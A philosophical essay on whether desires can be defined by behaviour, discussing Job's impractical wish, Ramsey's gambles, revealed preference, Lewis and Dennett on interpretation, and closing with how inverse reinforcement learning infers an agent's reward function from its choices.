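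This seems right about the parent, who can have a disposition that suits her wish without changing any of her beliefs. But Job would have to acquire a belief that he now thinks absurd.

### Stretching the conditions

Milligan objects that if we may add any conditions we like, everyone will have every disposition. He could claim to be disposed to create universes, provided he first turns into a deity bent on creating them. Strawson had already proposed that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include its being turned into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone assembled them into Milligan, but the heap has no such disposition now.

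Strawson's limit does not affect Job, who is already an agent. We also cannot forbid every change in the agent, because Milligan will applaud only if he comes to believe that the opera is over, and he may miss the moment if he has nodded off. We can look for a narrower rule by considering Gandhi. If Gandhi had come to believe that serial murder was desirable and that the time was right, he would presumably have tried to commit it. It would be absurd to conclude that he was disposed to murder people, because then everyone would be, and we could no longer use the word "disposition" to distinguish him from Jack the Ripper.

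Milligan therefore proposes that a triggering condition cannot include a change in what someone believes to be desirable, or in which acts they believe would bring about a desired result. The second restriction rules out the reply about Job, who would say the words only if he came to believe that words could undo a birth. At most, Job has a disposition to acquire a disposition. Milligan cites Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, for the view that this distinction is a quibble. He answers that it matters when we judge character, because someone disposed to murder is corrupt, while someone who might acquire that disposition is at worst morally weak.

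The example of Gandhi gives us a good reason to exclude changes in what people find desirable as triggers, but not changes in what they believe would work. Perhaps anyone would try to commit murder if he came to think it desirable. But on hearing that her missing husband might be in a hospital along the coast, one woman would set off within minutes, while another, glad to be rid of him, would stay at home. The two women differ in character before they hear the news, which only reveals the difference. If we care about dispositions because they reveal character, as Milligan does, we should count such news as a trigger.

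Even so, the reply is much less secure for Job than for the woman. News about a hospital leaves the rest of her mind as it was. Job would have to give up much of what he believes about time and causes to believe that a few words would undo his birth, and his wishes might not survive the change. He might also think harder about the consequences, since the ten children he is mourning would never have lived. A man can sincerely wish that he had never been born and still draw back if he thinks it might really happen. Job's contented friend, who has never thought about the matter, might find the offer tempting. What they would do in such strange circumstances is a poor guide to what they wish now, just as the cat's readiness to eat cream did not show that it was waiting for cream.

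Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it disappears as soon as the conditions for showing it arise. For example, an electric wire may have a safety device that cuts off the current at the first touch. The wire is live until then, but nobody who touches it will get a shock. Perhaps Job's readiness to undo his birth is like this. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind objections to action-based theories, and an obvious candidate is the assumption that a disposition always shows itself when its conditions arise. But we can tell the wire is live by measuring the voltage without touching it. If Job would not say the words even when he thought they would work, we would need some comparable way to look inside him before we could say that he had been disposed to say them.

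The wish that pi were rational is even harder to explain as a disposition to act. Schroeder doubts that such a desire consists even in what he would do if he were foolish enough to think he could fulfil it. Anyone who believed she could make pi rational would hardly understand what pi is, so we could learn little from her behaviour about the wish of someone who has followed the proof that pi is irrational.

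The strength of Job's wish is also difficult to explain by action. On the usual account, the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on when he believes he can satisfy either but not both. Job does not believe that any act would satisfy his wish, so it is never tested against another desire in this way. Yet it is obviously stronger than another man's idle wish that he had been born in Paris. Burdman (2025) argues that desires can vary in strength along several dimensions. If so, Job's wish may be strong because of how much it occupies and distresses him, even if it does not affect what he does.

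### Saying "I wish"

Three friends come to comfort Job and sit with him on the ground for seven days and nights. Nobody speaks, because the friends see how great his grief is. Then Job curses the day of his birth. Until then, his friends could not tell that he wished he had never been born, because a man who wished only that his children were alive could have sat in silence for the same week.

Although speaking is a kind of behaviour, a disposition to say that one wishes for something does not fit action-based theories of desire. These theories define a desire by actions that would bring about the thing desired, or that the person believes would do so. Job's curse does not undo his birth, and he does not think it will. If wishing were a disposition to say that one wishes, infants and dogs would also have no wishes, because they cannot speak.

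People can also say the words without having the wish. An actor playing Job curses the day Job was born at every performance and may go home happy. "I hope you are right" is sincere when Milligan's Mr Y says it to his best friend, but often just polite when someone says it to a rival. We therefore have to add that the speaker is sincere, which we can't tell from the words.

The obvious explanation is that Job is sincere in saying "I wish I had never been born" if he has that wish. This may well be true, but we cannot use it to define the wish, since it already mentions it. We might say instead that he is sincere if he believes he has the wish. But Milligan allows that people can believe they have a desire when they do not, and Russell's account of unconscious desire depends on mistakes about what we want. Since such a belief can be mistaken, it must be about something other than itself. Or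 we might say that a sincere speaker would say the same thing if he had no motive to deceive. We would then have to know what else Job wanted, and what he believed his friends would do when they heard him.

When someone's words conflict with her actions, we can go by her actions, as Pineda-Oliva does with the addict. Job makes no attempt to fulfil his wish, so his friends can't check his words against any such attempt. They can still notice whether he returns to the subject and whether what he says is consistent. Later in the same speech he asks why he was not stillborn, which is what we would expect if he meant the curse.

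Job does not seem to need any of this evidence. Smithies argues that we usually know what we want without observing ourselves or drawing inferences. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel. If a desire is a disposition to act, this feeling is only a sign of the desire, and we need some reason to trust it. The philosopher Krista Lawlor accepts that we often infer what we want from "internal promptings". That may be plausible for wine, since most drinkers have noticed what they do after feeling that way. It is much less plausible for Job, who has never had the chance to undo his birth and so has no experience of how he would act.

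### Rival theories and inactive wishes

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau keep the connection with action by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it. A desire can have this function even when it does not dispose anyone to act, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. This deals well with the nervous tennis player, because making her double-fault is not the function of her belief. It may also help with Job's wish, which perhaps comes from a part of the mind that exists to get people to change things and keeps working when nothing can be changed. But no state of anybody's mind has ever prevented its owner's birth, so it is hard to see how preventing his birth could be the specific function of Job's wish.

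Strawson connects desire with pleasure instead. In Smithies's version of this idea, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe it is so, or displeased when you believe it is not. Job can hardly come to believe that he was never born, so he will never feel the pleasure, but he does believe that he was born and is wretched about it. Smithies prefers to define desire by what we feel when we *imagine* the thing, partly because some people lose interest as soon as they believe they will get what they want. Job can imagine the world without him and feel relieved, whatever he would do if someone offered him the chance.

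The theory fits Job's wish better than the action-based theories do, but it may imply that people have desires they lack. Someone may enjoy imagining that he has left his work and family to live alone in the woods, but we would not normally say that he wants to. Smithies replies that he probably does want to a little, and wants much more to stay. Pleasure theories also face an objection from philosophers who think that pleasure usually comes from getting what we want. If they are right, a desire must be distinct from the pleasure. Carolyn Morillo's version identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine in the brain. On that view, whenever the thought of never having been born gave Job no pleasure, he would not desire it.

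Schroeder agrees with Morillo that the brain's dopamine system is the key to desire, but he thinks pleasure is only one of its effects. One piece of evidence is that rats without this system can still enjoy tastes. He holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive a kind of unconscious learning. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the system predicts how much reward is coming and subtracts that prediction from the reward that arrives. A positive result makes the creature more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a negative result makes it less likely to. In an example from Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain treats the smile as a reward, he is more likely to take that step again, and he wants her to smile, or wants the approval her smile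 expresses.

Unlike Juan, who can receive a smile, Job can never receive the news that he was not born, but Schroeder's theory does not require this. It treats a desire as a lasting arrangement in the brain, which Pober compares to a light bulb wired to a switch. The bulb is there even if nobody presses the switch, so Job could have the wish without acting on it. But this brain system learns what things are worth by encountering things of the same kind, and nobody has encountered his own non-existence. Most plausibly, Job wants not to suffer and sees that he would not have suffered if he had never been born, so his wish comes from a more basic desire and a belief. Pober's own revision, which identifies desire with the reward the brain predicts rather than the reward it receives, would need a similar answer.

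Schroeder admits that his theory can be hard to accept. It implies that a creature could want sunny days even if it could not move and felt no better when the sun came out. Action-based theories have trouble with inactive wishes because they require too much behaviour, but a theory that requires neither behaviour nor feeling may not seem to describe what we mean by wanting.

Philosophers who trace their view to Aristotle hold that to desire something is for it to appear good. Never having been born may appear good to Job even though he can do nothing about it. Pineda-Oliva objects that things go on appearing good after we get them, while most desires end. Once a woman believes she has spoken to her boss about a rise, she no longer wants to, although doing so may still seem to have been a good idea. He thinks the action-based theory explains this, because she is no longer disposed to do what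 she believes she has done. But she would do it if she came to believe that she had not. If someone can desire cooler weather because of what they would do after a change of belief, it is unclear why this woman does not still desire to speak to her boss. Pineda-Oliva could say that only new beliefs about how to get something count, not new beliefs about whether one already has it. He would then need a reason for drawing the line there, just as Milligan needs a reason for drawing it elsewhere.

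There may be no single mark of desire. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers separates the urge to act, which leads to action unless we inhibit it, from the positive or negative feeling that enters into our decisions. On this view, Job could have the feeling without the urge. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), keeps the idea that desires are dispositions, but holds that to want something is to be disposed to react as well as act in a characteristic pattern. Job's pattern might include envying the stillborn, dreading his birthday and feeling worse when someone congratulates him on a long life. His friends could observe some of these reactions, but they would need more than a week and would have to raise subjects such as his birthday.

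## Can behaviour show what someone wants without showing what they believe?

Nora leaves for work one morning without her umbrella. She may want to stay dry and expect sun, or, after a week of stifling heat, she may want to get wet and expect rain. Her neighbour sees the same walk to the bus stop either way. Unlike Job's friends, who had too little behaviour to go on, the neighbour has seen Nora act on her desire, but still can't tell what it was without knowing what weather she expected.

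In 1957, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach turned this point into an objection to behaviourism. Larry Hauser, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it the "intentional circle" and considers it the most influential technical argument against translating talk about the mind into talk about behaviour. Wanting to stay dry will make you carry an umbrella only if you think it might rain, and thinking it might rain will make you carry one only if you want to stay dry. So we cannot say what behaviour goes with the desire without mentioning a belief, or what behaviour goes with the belief without mentioning a desire. Smith's definition of desire explicitly refers to belief, which a definition by behaviour alone cannot do.

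### Gardeners, aunts and electric currents

Geach was criticising the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in many different ways. Ryle's example was a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Ullin Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, quotes Geach's reply that we are assuming, without saying so, that the gardener wants the garden to do well. A discontented servant who hoped to ruin it might expect rain just as firmly and do none of these things. Geach also mentioned Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market-place. If Johnson was standing there before the rain began, nobody unaware of the penance would have guessed from his bare head that he expected to get wet.

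In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tried to define expectation, which he thought was one of the attitudes most likely to be definable without mentioning others. His trial definition resembles Russell's account of desire. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station if he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfil, or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, so we have to add that he recognises her. He may also have gone to the railway station thinking it was the bus terminal, and then meeting her may surprise him, so we have to add something about where he thinks he is. If he isn't looking for her, or wants something else more, he may be neither relieved nor disappointed. Each repair brings back a belief or desire of the kind the definition was meant to avoid. Chisholm allowed that we might still manage without them for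 the simple expectations of infants and animals, and Najjar says roughly the same on Russell's behalf about simple desires.

A behaviourist can try to list the conditions under which a desire leads to action, and this works for some conditions. A paralysed woman who wants to move is disposed to move if able, and a doctor can describe in physical terms what is stopping her. But Hauser describes a harder case from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which people suppress every sign of pain by an effort of will, for ideological reasons. No injury stops them from groaning, and we can't explain why they don't groan without mentioning what they think and what they want.

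Place does not think that the objection refutes Ryle. He compares belief and desire to voltage and resistance in Ohm's law. The current in a wire depends on both, so neither predicts it alone, but resistance is still a disposition of the wire. The comparison seems right in one respect, because two dispositions can combine to produce one effect, so desires could still be dispositions if they always worked together with beliefs. But a physicist can keep the voltage fixed by using the same battery, and compare the currents in different wires. Nora's neighbour has only a single morning to consider, and he knows neither her belief nor her desire. He needs some way to hold one of them fixed while he investigates the other.

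### Ramsey's gambles

By 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out a way to separate belief from desire in people's choices, in "Truth and Probability". He assumed that people choose whatever they expect to be best, weighting each possible result by how strongly they believe it will happen. If a prize is worth 100 to Nora and she thinks she has a one in four chance of getting it, a ticket for it is worth 25 to her. An observer who sees only that she takes the ticket can't tell how much she values the prize or how likely she thinks she is to get it. Ramsey's solution was to find a proposition for which we can discover the strength of her belief before we know what any prize is worth to her.

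Suppose that Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to plain water. We offer her a choice between two gambles on the toss of a coin. With one she gets tea if it lands heads and water if it lands tails. With the other she gets water for heads and tea for tails. If she thought heads more likely, she would choose the gamble that pays tea for heads. In fact she doesn't mind which she has. We know that she cares about the prizes, since she prefers tea to water, so she must believe to degree one half that the coin will land heads. In symbols, if *p* is her degree of belief in heads, and T and W are the values of tea and water, her indifference means that

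*p*T + (1 − *p*)W = *p*W + (1 − *p*)T.

This simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(T − W) = 0. T and W differ, so *p* must be one half, whatever their values are.

We can now use the coin to measure how much Nora wants each drink. Suppose we set water at 0 and tea at 100. These numbers are arbitrary, like those assigned to the two fixed points on a thermometer. An even gamble between water and tea is then worth 50. If she is indifferent between this gamble and coffee for certain, coffee is also worth 50. If she is also indifferent between cocoa for certain and an even gamble between tea and coffee, cocoa is worth 75.

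We can now use these values to work out how likely Nora thinks it is to rain. We offer her either cocoa for certain or a gamble that gives her tea if it rains today and water if it stays dry. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in rain, multiplied by 100, must equal 75, so she thinks there is a three in four chance of rain. Yet she has left her umbrella at home. Either she wants to get wet or she dislikes carrying an umbrella more than getting soaked, and we could find out which by offering her a few more gambles.

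The method requires a lot of consistency. If Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she must also prefer tea to water. If the step from water to coffee equals the step from coffee to tea when we use a coin, the same must hold when we use any other proposition she believes to degree one half. There must also be enough outcomes to fill the gaps in the scale, as cocoa did. And she must not care about the coin for its own sake, because if she likes to see heads, her choices will reflect that as well as what she thinks the chances are. Ramsey called a proposition that someone does not care about for its own sake "ethically neutral". In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes Ramsey's supporting theorem as somewhat incomplete and proposes a new one that does not rely on this notion.

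Rain is not neutral in this way, because Nora may want hot tea more when she is wet. She might then like the gamble on rain even if she thought rain unlikely. Ramsey's answer was to count the weather as part of the prize, so we would have to find out how much she wants tea-when-wet.

A more basic worry is that Nora may not follow the rule of weighting values by degrees of belief. Suppose she hates uncertainty, and would accept coffee for certain in place of the even gamble even though coffee seems to her only a third of the way from water to tea. The method would still put coffee at 50. One could reply that "how much she wants coffee" just means the number that best fits her choices, but that number may not match what we ordinarily mean by the strength of a desire. Ramsey thought his rule was useful but only approximately true of people, and compared it with Newtonian mechanics.

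The method also relies on beliefs the subject must hold before the measuring begins. Nora has to understand the gambles and trust us to deliver the tea. Ramsey saw this, and imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who could persuade the subject of that power. Such an experimenter could offer Job the chance never to have been born, and so measure that wish on the same scale as his other desires. But the experimenter would have to know that Job believed the offer. Ramsey's method can therefore measure many beliefs and desires from choices, provided we can assume the subject believes that the outcomes on offer will be delivered.

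### Preference in economics

Economists have their own reason to want a behavioural account of wanting, since they see what people buy but seldom know what they feel. In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to base the theory of the consumer on choices alone. Suppose that tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £4 a jar, and Nora spends £12 on four packets of tea and one jar of coffee. She could have had two of each for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more tea. If coffee then goes up to £5 and she spends £14 on two of each, when her old basket would have cost £13, she has revealed the opposite preference, and her choices are inconsistent. Samuelson's theory, which economists came to call revealed preference theory, requires consumers not to do this. On a strict reading of the theory, preferring one basket to another is just a consistent pattern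 of such choices.

Like Russell's 1927 definition, the theory makes a claim that observation could disprove. But when an economist finds an inconsistency, the choices alone do not show why it arose. Nora may be muddled, or she may have lost her taste for tea. Or she may have heard that the shop is about to run out of coffee, in which case her preferences have not changed.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that people's choices can fail to match their preferences even when nobody is muddled. He used the prisoners' dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a moral code. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would have to say that each would rather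 serve a longer sentence than a shorter one. Sen thought it more natural to say that they acted as if they had preferences they lacked.

A defender can answer that each suspect preferred keeping faith with his partner to going free. That may be true, but it is easy to save the theory by including the action itself in what the person prefers. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His behaviour shows that he would rather riot than not, but this adds little to the fact that he chose to riot. It doesn't show that he wants a change of government, because he may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay out.

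The rioter, like Nora, acts on a desire that we can't identify until we know what he believes. Critics of revealed preference also cite Romeo, who drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive and will soon wake up, so he in fact chooses death over a life with her, though nobody thinks he prefers it.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this criticism. She thinks it shows only that economists need a "limited mentalism" about the options they model an agent as choosing between. Applied to Romeo, this would mean that, as he understood his situation, he chose between death and life without Juliet. Thoma argues that once we have described the options correctly, we can still treat preference itself as essentially behavioural.

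This concession seems sensible for an economist. Shoppers can usually read the labels, so the options as they see them are rarely far from the options on the shelf. It helps Nora's neighbour less. He was trying to find out whether she chose to get wet or to stay dry, and he can't describe her options until he knows what she believed about the weather. Thoma's defence keeps belief out of the definition of preference only because it has already used belief to say what the person chose.

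Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to another complaint, that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. This complaint is close to Braddon-Mitchell's objection about Brad's jealousy. Vredenburgh replies that critics assume too narrow a view of explanation. On the alternative she recommends, a theory can explain by unifying, which roughly means bringing many separate facts under a few patterns. If we know that Nora chooses tea over coffee at home, in cafés and on trains, we understand her order this morning better, although we haven't said what caused it.

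Revealed preference has the most trouble with things that nobody has ever offered us. Someone may prefer that blue whales survive, or that one candidate win an election in a country where she has no vote. The bride preferred a dry wedding day, which she could not buy. These preferences are the economic counterpart of Russell's impractical wishes. An economist can say that people prefer what they *would* choose if someone made the offer, but preference is then a disposition to choose rather than a pattern in actual choices, and it faces the same problems that Job's wish raised for dispositions to act.

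### Making sense of everything at once

All these accounts try to match a particular desire with particular behaviour. Hauser notes that a behaviourist can give this up and hold that we must account for someone's mental states together, from the whole of what she does. Ryle may already have left room for this. The philosophers who developed the idea furthest are often called interpretationists, because they think that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways we can best explain and predict by ascribing those beliefs and desires.

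Davidson came to the idea through language. If a stranger speaks a language we don't know, we could work out what she means if we knew what she believed, and much of what she believes if we knew what she meant. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that we therefore have to find out both at the same time, and takes decision theory, the mathematical study of choice that Ramsey helped to found, as a guide. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that he did this by holding one factor steady while studying the other. Ramsey had held belief steady with a coin, and Davidson did it by assuming that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true. If she utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain, we suppose that she has noticed the rain and guess that the sentence is about it.

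Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked a similar question about a man called Karl. Suppose we know every physical fact about Karl but nothing yet about his mind. How do those facts determine what he believes and wants? Lewis imagined an all-knowing investigator only to dramatise this question, not to ask how we might find out what Karl believes and wants.

Lewis proposed six principles that a correct account of Karl must more or less satisfy, and two of them matter most for desire. The Rationalization Principle requires us to give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what his body does. Lewis hoped to state this in Ramsey's terms, so that whatever Karl does has the highest expected value given his own beliefs and desires. The Principle of Charity requires us to represent Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, allowing for his history. More exactly, some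 common way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his, and some common set of basic values should lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs and to Karl's desires given his beliefs.

We need both principles to interpret Nora. Suppose that staying dry is worth 10 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying an umbrella is worth −1. If she thinks the chance of rain is 5 per cent, leaving the umbrella is worth 9.5 and taking it is worth 9, so she leaves it. Now suppose instead that getting wet is worth 10, staying dry is worth 0, and she thinks the chance of rain is 95 per cent. Leaving the umbrella is again worth 9.5, and taking it is worth −1. She has a good reason to leave it in both cases, so we cannot use the Rationalization Principle to choose between them. But if she has just read a forecast of unbroken sun, we can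 use the Principle of Charity to infer that she expects sun, and then conclude that she wants to stay dry.

Charity can accommodate unusual desires because it allows for a person's history. Hardly anyone wants to stand hatless in the rain, as Johnson did. But he had once refused to help his father at a bookstall in Uttoxeter, and was ashamed of it fifty years later. Once we know this, we can derive his desire from remorse and respect for a parent, which most of us share.

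The justification for charity is less obvious. Someone could insist that Nora has always wanted to be miserable but is mistaken about how to achieve it. She eats good food because she believes it will disgust her, and looks both ways before crossing the road because she believes this is how people get run over. With enough false beliefs of this sort, the perverse desire would fit everything she does. Her actions alone do not refute this account; we reject it because nobody with her experience would believe such things. Lewis defends charity as part of the common-sense theory that gives the words "belief" and "desire" their meaning. If he is right, we are not adding a guess to the evidence when we reject the account, because states that conflicted so completely with the theory would not count as beliefs and desires.

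Lewis gives behaviour a large role, but he was not a behaviourist. The physical facts he considers include everything inside Karl's body, how its parts affect one another, and what would happen in circumstances that never arise. In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Dennett (1981) relies much more on what an observer can predict.

### The intentional stance

Dennett says that we all constantly predict what things will do by treating them as rational agents, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to notice, and what it ought to want. People ought to want things like food, comfort and freedom from pain, and we need a special reason to attribute a bizarre desire. We then predict that the agent will do what serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett claims that being a believer is just being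 something whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. It really has a certain belief if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, and he treats desires in the same way.

Dennett illustrates the strategy's power with a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone and says, in effect, that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and should pick up some wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who could track every particle might make the same prediction, but only by calculating each turn of the wheel and the braking that avoided a collision five miles away. Dennett thinks a Martian who knew only the physics would have missed something real, because the husband could have taken another road or stopped at another shop and still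 have arrived with the wine. How well the strategy works is an objective fact, even though we choose whether to adopt it.

We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett's test would be too generous if it let the lectern pass, and he excludes it because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Strawson's Weather Watchers seem to fail for the same reason. If we say that one of them longs for sunshine and can do nothing about it, we predict that it will stand still, as we would have done anyway. By Dennett's test, they therefore have no desires, but this will seem right only to someone who was already unpersuaded by Strawson's story.

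The test does much better with people who act on some of their desires and not on others. For months before her wedding, the bride looked up rainfall records, chose a garden over a hall and checked the forecast every morning. Her behaviour makes sense only if she wanted a dry day. She knows that it rained, and nothing suggests that her preference has changed. It is simpler to suppose that she now regrets the rain than that her desire vanished when the rain began, and this also predicts how she will talk about the photographs. Her regret leads to no action that could fulfil it, but it is part of the best account of her behaviour as a whole.

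What people say is also part of the pattern. Dennett asks how we could attribute to anyone a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy if the person had not ordered it. Likewise, we could hardly attribute the wish that pi were rational to anyone who had not told us about it. But Dennett adds that putting a desire into words often makes it more definite. If a waiter asked how many baked beans we wanted, we would have to name a number, and would then have some interest in getting that many. Someone who says she wishes that pi were rational may have had only a vague wish for a tidier mathematics until she looked for words to express it.

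### What a thermostat wants

We can adopt the intentional stance towards a thermostat too. We might say that it turns off the boiler because it wants the room to be at twenty degrees and believes the room has reached that temperature. Dennett is willing to talk this way, but thinks it credits the thermostat with too much. A thermostat has no idea of heat, rooms or boilers. If we connected the same mechanism to other equipment, it could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, we should say that it wants some quantity to be higher or lower, and that this quantity is temperature only because of what we have attached the thermostat to.

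Dennett then imagines improving the device. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that we can tell it how cold we are, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It begins to choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to a water tank and have it work properly, and leaves fewer things that its states could sensibly be about. Eventually only one interpretation is practically possible, and Dennett is then prepared to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

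On this view, a thermostat and a person differ in degree. Jonathan Bennett looks for a sharper difference in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sorts of sensation, and Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything that all these movements, and no others, share. They form a group only because, each time, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A simple thermostat closes the same switch by the same mechanism every time, so we can describe the mechanism without mentioning wants and lose nothing. This is a better reason to deny that the thermostat has desires than Russell's appeal to physics in the case of the river, because we could know all the physiology of an animal and still need to mention hunger to see what its movements had in common.

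### Two accounts of Job

Dennett admits that two rival interpretations of someone may be about equally good, and better than any other we can devise. He thinks there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has, though both interpretations describe real patterns in the person's behaviour. He thinks this possibility is practically negligible for human beings, who do so much that rival accounts soon diverge. If two accounts of Nora disagree about the umbrella, for instance, we need only see whether she hangs out her washing.

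This reassurance is weaker for wishes that lead to no action. On one account, Job wishes he had never been born, although the wish would fade if he thought it might come true. On another, he wants his pain to stop and his children back, and cursing the day of his birth is how someone in his state expresses those desires. Both accounts predict that he would sit in silence for a week and then curse, and that he would draw back if someone offered to undo his birth. They differ only on whether he has the wish, and observing more of his behaviour may never decide between them. If Dennett is right, there may then be no answer. That is easier to accept about a compulsive thief, whose desires Lewis also thought too confused to fit any account perfectly, than about Job, who might reasonably feel he knows what he wishes.

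Lewis refused to accept such a tie between accounts that fit perfectly. He wrote that if anyone proved that his principles allowed two perfect solutions that disagreed about what Karl believes or wants, they would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. But he had more reason for confidence than Dennett, because his data were not limited to what an observer of behaviour could gather. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) came to think that he had put the problem too individualistically and that we should consider Karl along with others of his kind. We might then identify Job's wish by what the same brain state does in people who can act on their wishes. Job's three friends could not make this comparison, because they have only his words and his silence.

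## How far can an AI system's goals be worked out from its actions?

Someone studying an AI system can often put it in the same situation a thousand times and count what it does, then change one detail and count again. Job's friends had only one week of his behaviour to go on, and could not rerun it with something changed. Computer scientists have also described the problem of inferring goals from behaviour mathematically, in a way that applies to any agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. This lets them prove how much an observer could learn about an agent's goals even with unlimited observations of its behaviour.

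### Working backwards from actions to rewards

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. Programmers write a reward function that scores each action the system might take in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to get a high total. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write scores that would get a robot to scramble an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from earlier work.

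Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) suggested two uses for it. A machine could learn a skill by watching an expert, and a scientist could find out what an animal or other natural system is trying to maximise.

The observer has to supply a lot of information. She specifies the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take, how each action tends to change the situation, and how much less a reward counts for coming later. She also supplies the agent's policy, which is what it does in each situation, or a sample of behaviour from which to estimate the policy. The method then produces a reward function that would make sense of the policy, assuming the agent is trying to get as much reward as it can, perhaps with some random lapses.

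Economists have long used much the same method to estimate people's preferences, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have developed similar mathematics. In the largest published application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their function had 360 million adjustable numbers. The resulting route recommendations were 16 to 24 per cent better on a global measure of route quality.

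Google could have learned the policy directly, without the rewards, if it had only wanted to copy what drivers did. But a copied policy doesn't help when a bridge closes and drivers have to take a route they have not taken before. If we know what they care about, we can work out which detour they would prefer. People want to know the goals of AI systems largely for the same reason, so it matters whether the method finds the right ones.

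### A reward that fits everything

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example of how inferring goals from actions can fail. If every action in every situation earns a reward of zero, no course of action is better than any other. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits any behaviour equally well, including that of a chess champion, a hungry dog or a river.

Ng and Stuart Russell call this problem degeneracy. Their remedy is to look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere. They offer this as a heuristic. It is sensible for an expert pilot, whose way of flying presumably matters, but it can exaggerate how strong a preference is, since a man who always takes tea instead of coffee may prefer it only slightly.

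Later methods usually allow for lapses by assuming that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. A common rule for a choice between two options, A and B, is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β*d*)).

Here *d* is the reward from A minus the reward from B, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses the better option. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. If β is large and positive, it nearly always takes the better option, and if β is negative, it tends to take the worse one.

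Suppose a program picks A nine times in ten. Then exp(−β*d*) must be 1/9, so β*d* is ln 9, or about 2.2. This rules out the reward of zero, since *d* would then be zero and the program would pick A only half the time. But we know only the product of β and *d*, and very different programs have the same product.

| β | *d* | What the program would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | It has a fairly strong preference for A and makes rather unreliable choices. |
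| 2.2 | 1 | It has a milder preference for A and makes more reliable choices. |
| −1 | −2.2 | It prefers B and usually ends up with what it does not want. |

Watching the same choice a million times would let us estimate the figure of 2.2 more precisely, but it would not help us separate β from *d*.

### Fixing the scale and the sign

Rewards have no natural unit, so for a single agent the difference between the first two programs is mostly like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It matters when we compare agents, because two programs may both pick A nine times in ten even though one cares more than twice as much about the result and is correspondingly less reliable.

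We can learn more about the program's relative preferences from its other choices. If it also picks B over C three times in four, then β times the difference between B and C is ln 3, or about 1.1. The difference between A and B is therefore twice the difference between B and C, whatever β is. The rule also predicts that the program will pick A over C about 96 per cent of the time, which we can check. This assumes that β stays the same from one choice to the next, and it might not if some choices are harder than others.

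To find β itself, we need a known reward difference. Suppose we are told that D is worth exactly 1 more to the program than E. If the program picks D about 73 per cent of the time, β must be 1, and the difference between A and B must be 2.2. Ramsey used a fair coin in a similar way, but he could find one by offering gambles. We can't work out how much more D is worth than E from any set of choices between these options.

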